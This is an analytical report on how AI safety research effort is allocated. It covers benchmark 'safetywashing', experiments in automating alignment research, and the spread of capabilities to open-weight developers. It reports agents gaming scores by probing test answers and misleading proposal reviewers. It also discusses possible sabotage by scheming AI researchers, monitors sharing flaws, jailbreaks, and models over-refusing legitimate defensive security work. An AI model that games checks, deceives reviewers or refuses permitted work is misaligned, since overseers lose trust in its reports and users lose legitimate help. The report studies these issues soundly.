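A paper's topic also doesn't reliably show its purpose. One interpretability paper may look for signs of deception, while another helps engineers find out why a model makes arithmetic errors. The team behind the count wanted to score every paper for its relevance to existential risk, but found that language models did this badly and that human judgements could be contradictory. A reader of *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* asked for a similar distinction, between "local" alignment, which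 makes current models behave well, and alignment that would still hold for a system far more intelligent than people.

A topic with few papers might need only a few. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 research areas from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. An area scored high on importance if solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage), and high on tractability if another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Testing models for deception, scheming and related traits scored 4.75 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, the third-highest product of the two scores. The specialists rated some research into models' inner reasoning, part of the most popular conference topic, as important but too difficult for that budget.

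These ratings suggest that 34 papers on scheming and deception are too few. But only four people rated the tests for deception. O'Brien and colleagues also encouraged the 53 respondents to rate only areas they knew well, and people tend to think their own subject is important, so the ratings may be too high.

### What the companies publish

Delaney and colleagues also sorted by topic the 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were on human feedback, 19 on interpretability, 10 on robustness and 9 on safety evaluations. Only six, or 7.5 per cent, were on power-seeking, safety by design, model organisms, multi-agent safety or control.

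This distribution is roughly what we would expect from the incentives, but it isn't evidence of drift. It covers a single period, and Delaney and colleagues included only papers relevant to large-scale accidents or misuse, so they have no comparable figure for ordinary product safety. Their search also missed some work, such as DeepMind's research on cooperation between AI systems. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, which may reflect the company's history and values more than commercial pressure.

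A larger study suggests that companies' safety research has shifted away from product safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. Of these papers, 1,178 dealt with safety or reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while their attention to problems in use, such as bias, declined.

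Only 4 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, factual errors, copyright or similar matters, compared with 6 per cent of the universities'. After adjusting for shared authorship, the companies had nine papers on medical settings and six on behaviour such as flattery and persuasion. No paper from either group dealt with addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots, although the developer Character.ai was already facing lawsuits over this. These counts come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, so they will have missed some papers.

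Strauss and colleagues complain that companies neglect the harm their products do now. They blame commercial incentives, but also a belief in existential risk that treats the model itself as the source of danger. If they are right about the effect of that belief, concern about catastrophe has taken attention away from product safety, whereas critics of the industry usually fear the reverse.

However, their alignment category includes work on making models helpful as well as work on deception and power-seeking, so it could grow quickly without any increase in catastrophic-risk work. Companies also have reasons to keep product research private, since anyone suing them could use a record of how a chatbot harmed its users. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database, although developers use both widely. So the companies may be doing much more product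 safety work than they publish.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

Some work that counts as safety research may do little for either purpose. For *Safetywashing*, which compares safety benchmarks with general ability, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and several universities took 26 chat models, all from 2024 or earlier, and collected their scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then combined these into one ability score for each model:

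$$c_i = \sum_j B_{ij} w_j$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s score on test $j$, after all the tests are put on a common scale. The weights $w_j$ are chosen so that the weighted sum captures as much of the variation between models as possible (the first principal component). It captured about 71 per cent.

Next, the researchers ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, always treating a higher benchmark score as safer. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the two rankings are identical. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe. For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, and the researchers called anything below 40 per cent low. Some of the results were:

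| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Long-text questions used in oversight research | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% |
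| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general ability and training compute. A company can raise these scores by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. They also think that people accept work as safety research because a safety team did it, and that grant applicants describe ordinary capability work as safety to win funding. The temptation to mislabel work this way will grow as donors spend more, so more money could lower the fraction of the field doing relevant work.

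Safety research can still be useful when its measures correlate highly with capability across models. The Brier score, which measures how well a model judges its own uncertainty, correlates at 95.5 per cent with accuracy across chat models, but it can still show which of two methods works better on the same model. A similar defence may apply to oversight research, which uses hard questions to test whether a weak supervisor can get correct answers out of a stronger model. The result that matters there is the supervisor's success rather than the stronger model's own score. The researchers reply that limits on how a benchmark should be used tend to break down once it becomes popular.

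They also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. They left out areas without established benchmarks, such as transparency and hidden triggers planted in models, so "around half" doesn't apply to safety research as a whole.

These correlations are the basis for the study's warning that some safety problems shrink as models improve while others grow. Customers notice wrong answers much sooner than a model's hazardous knowledge of pathogens. Commercial pressure may therefore lead companies to assign safety staff to some of the problems that larger models would have reduced anyway.

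### Whether the balance has shifted

None of these studies gives the split of staff or money at two dates, which would be needed to show a drift towards product safety. The incentives make such a drift likely, as does the fact that spending on filters and monitoring rises with every new user. OpenAI's closure of its Superalignment team is also consistent with it. But research published at the conferences has moved towards catastrophic-risk topics, and research published by the companies has moved away from the harms of products in use. The drift is therefore plausible, but it is more likely to have happened in the companies' unpublished work than in published research.

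Even the present balance is very uncertain. Catastrophic-risk work has a 5 per cent share if only the third row of the conference table counts, and 42 per cent if all the papers on interpretability, oversight and monitoring count as well. With a range that wide, a real change could easily go undetected. Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by splitting its safety compute figure into catastrophic-risk and product safety work.

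How much an undetected drift away from catastrophic risk would matter depends on the measure of safety effort. Conference safety papers increased 15.5-fold from 2022 to 2025, while all accepted papers increased 2.5-fold. Papers on catastrophic risk would therefore have grown faster than AI research unless their share of safety papers fell to less than a sixth of its 2022 level. But the estimated number of technical safety researchers only doubled in those three years, so if the fraction working on catastrophic risk had halved, their number wouldn't have grown.

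## Whether AI systems can do the added safety work

The safety field can't train researchers, or find people to lead them, as fast as its funding grows. Over a year or two, ten times as much money probably buys only two to two and a half times as much work from human researchers. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, could remove this limit, because anyone who can pay for the compute can run a thousand copies as easily as ten. If agents could do the whole job at a fixed hourly price, ten times as much money would buy ten times as much work.

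### When safety and capability both speed up

The same agents can also make models more capable. Let $s$ be the share of a developer's research effort that goes to safety, and let AI multiply the output of safety research by $m_S$ and that of capability research by $m_C$. Then

$$\frac{\text{safety work}}{\text{capability work}} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{m_S}{m_C}$$

Anthropic put safety's share of its research compute at about 6 per cent for one week in July 2026. At that share, a developer does 6.4 units of safety work for every 100 units of capability work. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as productive, the developer does 64 units of safety work for every 1,000 of capability work, which is the same proportion. The adequacy ratio then stays the same if each unit of capability work requires a fixed amount of safety work, and falls if each unit requires more than the last.

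Any work that AI doesn't speed up also falls behind. If a developer makes ten years of progress in one year, legislators have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

The ratio improves only if $s$ rises or $m_S$ exceeds $m_C$. For example, doubling the safety share to 12 per cent gives 13.6 units of safety work per 100 of capability work. Carlsmith therefore calls for the "differential use of frontier AI labor", or deliberately putting the best AI systems to work on safety.

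Both multipliers have a ceiling, because some steps still need people. If AI can't speed up a fraction $f$ of the work and makes the rest $k$ times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of

$$m = \frac{1}{f + (1-f)/k}$$

When $f$ is a fifth, $m$ can never exceed 5, however fast the agents become. This already assumes that researchers spend all the time they save on the remaining fifth, so only more people, or fewer steps that need them, can raise the ceiling. Equal progress in AI can then have unequal effects. Suppose people must still do a fifth of safety research but only a tenth of capability research:

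| Speed-up of the automated steps | Safety research | Capability research | Safety relative to capability, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.8 times | 0.92 |
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 5.3 times | 0.68 |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 9.2 times | 0.52 |
| No limit | 5 times | 10 times | 0.50 |

The fractions are only illustrative, but they show why it matters which parts of safety research agents can do.

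### Repairing ten known faults

The most detailed test so far comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. They asked whether agents could find ways to train ten common faults out of small open-weight models:

| Fault | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Drops a correct answer because the user believes something else |
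| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
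| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Then five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result to a forum shared by all five. The agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from Claude or any stronger model, or to train on the test questions. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read their code to enforce these rules.

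The score for each benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

$$\text{fraction closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A model that goes from 60 to 80 per cent has closed half of the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed, which is lower when results are uneven. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

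Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues picked for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always helped in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to pass particular tests. But when the agents worked towards a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over.

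### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the ten faults. The researchers had worked in technical safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen's team carried out and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

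The agents were also cheap, at about $4 an hour each in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours cost roughly $960, plus the chips for training, and one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers submitted an idea once and never saw how it scored. The agents tried about 150 methods per fault and kept the best, so luck also inflated their score. If the scores of 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest would be about 8 points too high. Anthropic's chart for deception makes the difference look larger still, because it compares the agents' best methods (85 per cent) with the average human idea (20 per cent). Anthropic's text says the agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human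 idea.

A fairer test would let the researchers run experiments and revise their ideas for several days. Even so, the experiment makes a good case for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. Starting from a human idea made no clear difference to the agents' results, but all of them still drew on human research, because they began by reading the literature. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods they proposed were versions of one published technique. For a new kind of fault, agents would have no literature to read and no benchmark to test their methods on.

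Chen and colleagues had called an earlier version *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to faults that researchers already understand well.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. Automated safety research will eventually need this arrangement, in which a weaker model that people trust improves a stronger one that they don't yet trust. But Sonnet 5 picked its best attempt using the same audit that produced the 65 per cent. Anthropic's own training also has to deal with many problems besides these ten, and nobody has checked whether Sonnet 5's repairs would last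 through further training on other tasks.

### Earlier experiments

Anthropic's fellows had already automated narrower pieces of safety work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help.

A month later, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues experimented on a harder problem, how people might supervise AI systems more intelligent than themselves. They had a weak model label training examples for a stronger one. The weak model makes mistakes, but the aim is for the strong model to perform as well as it would have with correct labels. If the weak model scores 60, and the strong model scores 80 with correct labels and 75 with the weak model's labels, the strong model has recovered 15 of the 20 points between them, or 0.75 of the difference.

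Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents recovered 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour including compute. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another of their good methods failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the better methods on a full-sized Claude model with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they adapted it badly, but the result would look the same if the method depended on quirks of small models.

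Some agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On one task, agents found the right answers to the five test questions they were least sure of by changing their answers and seeing whether their scores went up.

In its post about the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic observes that its models already help develop their successors, and asks whether they can help alignment researchers as much. The experiment can't show whether they can, because it measured only $m_S$, and only for one task.

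### Research without a score

Agents do much worse when they get no feedback on whether they are making progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents ran on Opus 4.8, the same model that had repaired the ten faults. One question, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was how to control the personas that language models adopt, which is close to safety research. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was trained on.

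The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and a supply of chips. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to patch a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer prose. An author of each original paper then reviewed the corresponding paper by the agents. On a scale of 1 to 6, one of the agents' papers got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

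Both agents began with sensible ideas but gave them up after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches in 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no approach could work. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

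Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that several of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself beyond human control. But they repeated one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. These results suggest that agents can do the engineering in a research project but still need people to judge what is worth testing and when to start again. That judgement is part of the work that sets the ceiling on $m_S$.

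### Why scored work comes first

A score lets an agent learn from its failures without understanding them very well. The agents that repaired faults could try something, soon see whether it had helped, and build on what worked. Developers can also train models directly on scored tasks, so agents should keep improving fastest at those.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, success means improving a clear measure. In what he calls normal science, people have to interpret results but can test their interpretations with more experiments. In conceptual research, such as deciding whether a plan for controlling superintelligence would work, people can only think and argue, and they have a poor record of settling such questions.

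Capability research has many metrics to improve. Much of alignment research is normal science, but some of it is conceptual. If agents first take over work that can be scored, they will probably speed up capability research more than safety research, so $m_C$ will exceed $m_S$. However, Carlsmith notes that safety experiments often need much less compute than capability experiments, and that developers have commercial reasons to train agents for good judgement, because they need it for product design, business strategy and capability research itself.

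Chen and colleagues expect safety research to lose its quick feedback too. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each test took two days, five agents could make five attempts in 48 hours instead of about 150. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to forecast which attempts will succeed, so that researchers run fewer slow experiments.

### Carlsmith's plan and its critics

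Carlsmith thinks developers should nevertheless try extremely hard to automate alignment research. AI systems that speed up capability research will create a feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. If safety still depends on "slow, scarce humans" at that point, he expects those humans to run out of time unless developers hold capability back a great deal.

His target is to build AI that can safely do all of the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, which is short of solving the whole problem. This should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, so if people could build one unaided, they could also build the AI researchers first and then work with them.

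Carlsmith's plan starts with experimental work, which people can check fairly well. Large numbers of AI systems would run experiments to develop better ways of checking conceptual work. For instance, they might keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce those results. A method of supervision that passed such tests would give people some reason to trust AI on questions they can't judge themselves. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can reach this stage without major conceptual advances, but admits he could be wrong.

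The most serious objection is that automated safety research could contain errors that nobody notices. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Security Institute, argues that such research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if the AIs doing it have no hidden aims. Developers can't release a powerful model to see whether it causes a catastrophe, so they have to judge its safety from indirect evidence, which people can systematically misjudge. An AI trained on human approval would learn to produce research that looks right to people, so its remaining mistakes would tend to be the ones they miss.

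Combining the evidence is difficult even if each study is sound. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of passing each of ten safety tests. If the tests are independent, it passes all ten about once in ten million times. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten share a flaw that lets any model through, it passes all ten at least 5 per cent of the time. Automated researchers with the same training are likely to share flaws. In the experiment on ten faults, the agents, the monitor that approved their code and the system that later looked for cheating all ran on Opus 4.8.

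This objection applies less to the experimental work Carlsmith wants to start with, and he agrees that conceptual work is harder to check. The disagreement is over whether doing the experimental work first can make the conceptual work safe. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even routine experiments involve small judgements that affect the conclusion. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file with "scheming" in its name, which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. They also doubt that existing supervision methods can handle pieces of evidence that share flaws. Their doubts seem justified for now, because nobody has yet shown that a method developed on checkable questions works on uncheckable ones.

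Using AI systems with hidden aims as researchers would be worse, because they could sabotage the research or hold back their best ideas. The system that looked for cheating found it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts to repair faults. Most cases were harmless, such as rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance, but in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer of its proposal. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that later models might not.

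### Who gets the AI labour

Carlsmith lists a shortage of resources among the main ways his plan could fail. A developer might have AI systems that are excellent safety researchers and still give them too little compute or time, so the ability to automate safety work doesn't guarantee that enough of it gets done.

Anthropic reported that in that week in July 2026, safety received 12 per cent of the compute for AI-led research and 6 per cent of all research compute. These figures seem to be the only public statement of how a company divides its AI research labour. If AI-led projects used a quarter of all research compute, safety received only 4 per cent of the compute for the other projects. If every project became AI-led and the division stayed the same, safety's overall share would double to 12 per cent without anyone campaigning for it.

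That would be welcome, but one week's figures are weak evidence that it will happen. Anthropic may have handed its easily scored safety tasks to AI early. If so, safety's share would fall as more capability research became AI-led. Even with safety's share at 12 per cent, AI-led capability work gets about seven times as much compute as AI-led safety work.

Automation also gives developers more control over how much safety research happens. A human researcher who is refused chips can still do some useful work, or leave for an organisation that will provide them, but an AI researcher cannot run without them. OpenAI failed to supply the compute it had promised its Superalignment team. If the team had been made up of AI researchers, its work would have stopped. Donors can rent agents for outside safety groups, though not always the best ones. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest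 model because the company had limited Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research. Such limits may be sensible, since the same ability would help outsiders build dangerous systems, but they leave independent safety researchers with weaker assistants than the developers have.

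## Whether safety effort spreads to as many developers as capability does

Nearly all the evidence on company safety effort so far comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Other developers can build a given kind of model more cheaply every year, but they don't necessarily expand their safety teams as they catch up. If they don't, it will be hard to tell from the field's totals. Suppose three leading developers have 100 safety staff each and seven followers have one each. If investment rises tenfold and only the leaders hire in proportion, the total goes from 307 to 3,007. The exponent $a$ is then 0.99 for the whole industry, even though it is zero for seven of the ten developers.

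### How capability spreads

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the spread by the falling cost of training. A developer who invests $i$ dollars gets $f_h(i)$ arithmetic operations from its chips, and its algorithms turn those operations into performance $p$:

$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

The number of operations that machine-learning chips deliver per dollar has doubled about every two years, and between 2012 and 2022 better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates divide the cost of reaching a given performance by about 3.6 each year. If language models followed the same path, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $28 million in a year and just over $2 million in three years.

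Pilz and colleagues divide the result into two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, because it costs less. The performance effect lets each developer get more from the same budget, so the biggest spenders move ahead as others reach their previous level. Dangerous abilities should therefore usually appear first at the companies that spend the most, which also have most of the safety staff. Smaller companies get these abilities later, followed eventually by individuals. If a leading company shelved a new model because it couldn't control it, the ability to build such a model would still spread.

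The leaders can lengthen the delay before others catch up by raising their spending faster than others do or by keeping their algorithms secret. The delay matters less where extra performance stops being useful. Once a model is good enough to help someone make a weapon, further progress by the leaders doesn't stop followers from reaching that level. A developer that publishes a model's weights immediately spares everyone else the cost of training it.

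### How long the delay is

Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) by an average of four months on this index. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the gap at three months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports tests of two Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks only. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also had them attack a simulated company network, a task it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months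 earlier, and V4-Pro did worse. Overall, AISI puts the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

The American institute, CAISI, got similar results. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model about four months behind on cyber tasks and six months behind overall.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that these delays measure how long ago a closed model first reached the same level. A follower can be four months behind and still far below today's best model if the leaders have just made a big jump. They made one in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better on AISI's cyber tests than earlier models. AISI doesn't assume that followers will repeat that jump as quickly, and they probably haven't so far, since Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was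 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

The delay may also be longer than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applies to Epoch AI's four-month estimate, the delay would be nearly eight months, which is still short compared with the years it takes to train a safety researcher.

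There seems to be no current public count of developers who have trained a model above a given scale, but Epoch AI's table of models is a partial substitute. GPT-4 took about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train and scored 126 on the index when OpenAI released it in March 2023. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and OpenAI had each released an open-weight model that scored above 140 but took between a fifth and a quarter as many operations to train, so a count of models trained at GPT-4's scale or above would leave out all five.

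The followers' models are also cheaper to use. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both models always solved. V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Comparing developers' safety effort

The broadest comparison of safety effort is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes the index twice a year. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that seven researchers and governance experts used public information and the companies' own answers to grade nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

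No company scored higher than a C+ in the 2026 AI Safety Index. The table compares five companies' 2026 scores with their scores in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025). The 2026 scores are those reported in eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
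|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 |

At its rate of improvement over the past year, DeepSeek would need about 15 years to reach Google DeepMind's current score on the index, though its models are less than a year behind in capability. Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition, and Mistral, a French company new to the index, came last.

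The scores are a poor measure of spending. Companies score higher for disclosing more, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, so some of them may do more than the reviewers could see. Mistral, which releases its models openly, said the index's framework doesn't suit how it develops them. eWeek warns that the scores don't certify how safely a model behaves in use. A change of a tenth of a point, such as DeepSeek's, could easily come from one or two reviewers judging differently.

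The Future of Life Institute also designed the index to pressure companies through their reputations, because it thinks competition may reward profits over safety. If Meta improved to rank higher, its improvement came from campaigning rather than automatic growth.

Direct tests of the followers' models are more informative. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests. But it refused none of ten tasks that developed an attack step by step without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the cyber tasks that SaferAI couldn't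 finish the test.

Other Chinese models did no better. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but usually complied when the testers tried again. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't block offensive cyber work at all. The Next Web reports that another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because xAI and Google host these models, they can at least fix them.

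Followers show some sign of adopting the leaders' habits. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 in June. In August it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic had released Mythos in a similar way in April. Z.ai seems to have taken these precautions because its model had become dangerous, which is what the optimists would predict. But two weeks isn't long, and Z.ai admitted that it couldn't control what people did with the weights afterwards.

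Small developers behind the frontier can't afford to match the leaders' spending on safety. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and has doubled every year since 2022. If it doubles again, it will reach $210 million in 2026, less than the roughly $360 million of compute that Anthropic's safety research may have used in a single quarter.

A lack of money doesn't explain xAI's low safety score, however. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that Grok 4 took nearly eight times as many operations to train as OpenAI's GPT-5, yet xAI's score is less than a third of OpenAI's. A developer can evidently reach the largest scale of training without increasing its safety effort to match.

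### Copied knowledge and repeated practice

Shared safety methods and tools could spread as widely as capability does, because developers with less money can use what richer ones have learned. Once a researcher publishes a way to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, other developers can copy it without paying for the research again. Mistral has released a small open-weight classifier, Shieldstral, that any developer can use to screen text and images.

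Each developer has to pay for its own safety practice, though. It must test every new model, run the classifiers, protect the weights from theft and employ people to deal with misuse. A company that competes on price has a reason to skip some of this, even if it knows how to do it.

How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Suppose ten developers have equally capable models. Three careful leaders serve 90 per cent of all users, and seven followers share the rest. Give each leader a failure rate of 1 and each follower a failure rate of 10. Everyday harm depends on the average failure rate, weighted by users:

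$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.9$$

The chance that at least one developer causes a large accident depends on the sum of the failure rates, if each chance is small and every developer runs a similar risk whatever its number of users:

$$3 \times 1 + 7 \times 10 = 73$$

Deliberate misuse depends on the highest failure rate, 10, because someone who wants a weapon can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. The table shows how far each kind of harm falls if the leaders halve their own failure rates by doing more practice, and if they instead publish a technique that halves the failure rate of every developer who pays to use it:

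| Kind of harm | Leaders improve their own practice | All ten use the technique | One follower doesn't use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday harm to users | 24% | 50% | 46% |
| Large accident at any developer | 2% | 50% | 43% |
| Misuse of the weakest model | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Total safety effort is a fair guide to how well people are protected from everyday harm, since most of it goes to the models that most people use. It is almost useless as a guide to protection from misuse. As long as one equally capable model has weak safeguards, the leading developers could spend ten times as much on safety without making a determined attacker's task any harder. For large accidents, the total is more useful than for misuse but less useful than for everyday harm, because every careless developer adds to the danger, but each additional careful one reduces it a little.

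Total effort does matter for producing safety knowledge, because teams that publish their results can build on one another's work, and a good technique is equally useful whoever finds it. More research by leading developers can therefore reduce misuse, but only if they publish it and the least careful developer adopts it.

With open-weight models, even a careful developer can't guarantee this, because anyone who downloads the weights decides which safeguards to keep. AISI says that developers can't monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model after release, and that people can often easily undo the model's training to refuse. In the example, the developer that doesn't use the technique could then be one person with enough hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

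### Whether leaders can protect everyone else

Optimists reasonably reply that if the leading developers have the strongest models, they can use them to defend people against weaker ones. A leader's model could find flaws in widely used software, and engineers could fix them before a follower's model could find them. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders own far more chips, so they could still run many more copies of a model for defence after followers had caught up in ability. AISI calls the delay before open-weight models catch up a "preparation time" for defenders.

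Followers' models can help with defence too. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, according to Axios. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards kept the leading American models from helping.

Defenders have only part of the delay to work with, because finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until people install the fix. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most attacks use known flaws that organisations haven't yet fixed, because installing an update often means testing it first and stopping their systems. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic says Windows updates typically take seven days to reach 90 per cent of the devices in a managed fleet. Mythos Preview needed less than a day to turn some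 published fixes into working attacks.

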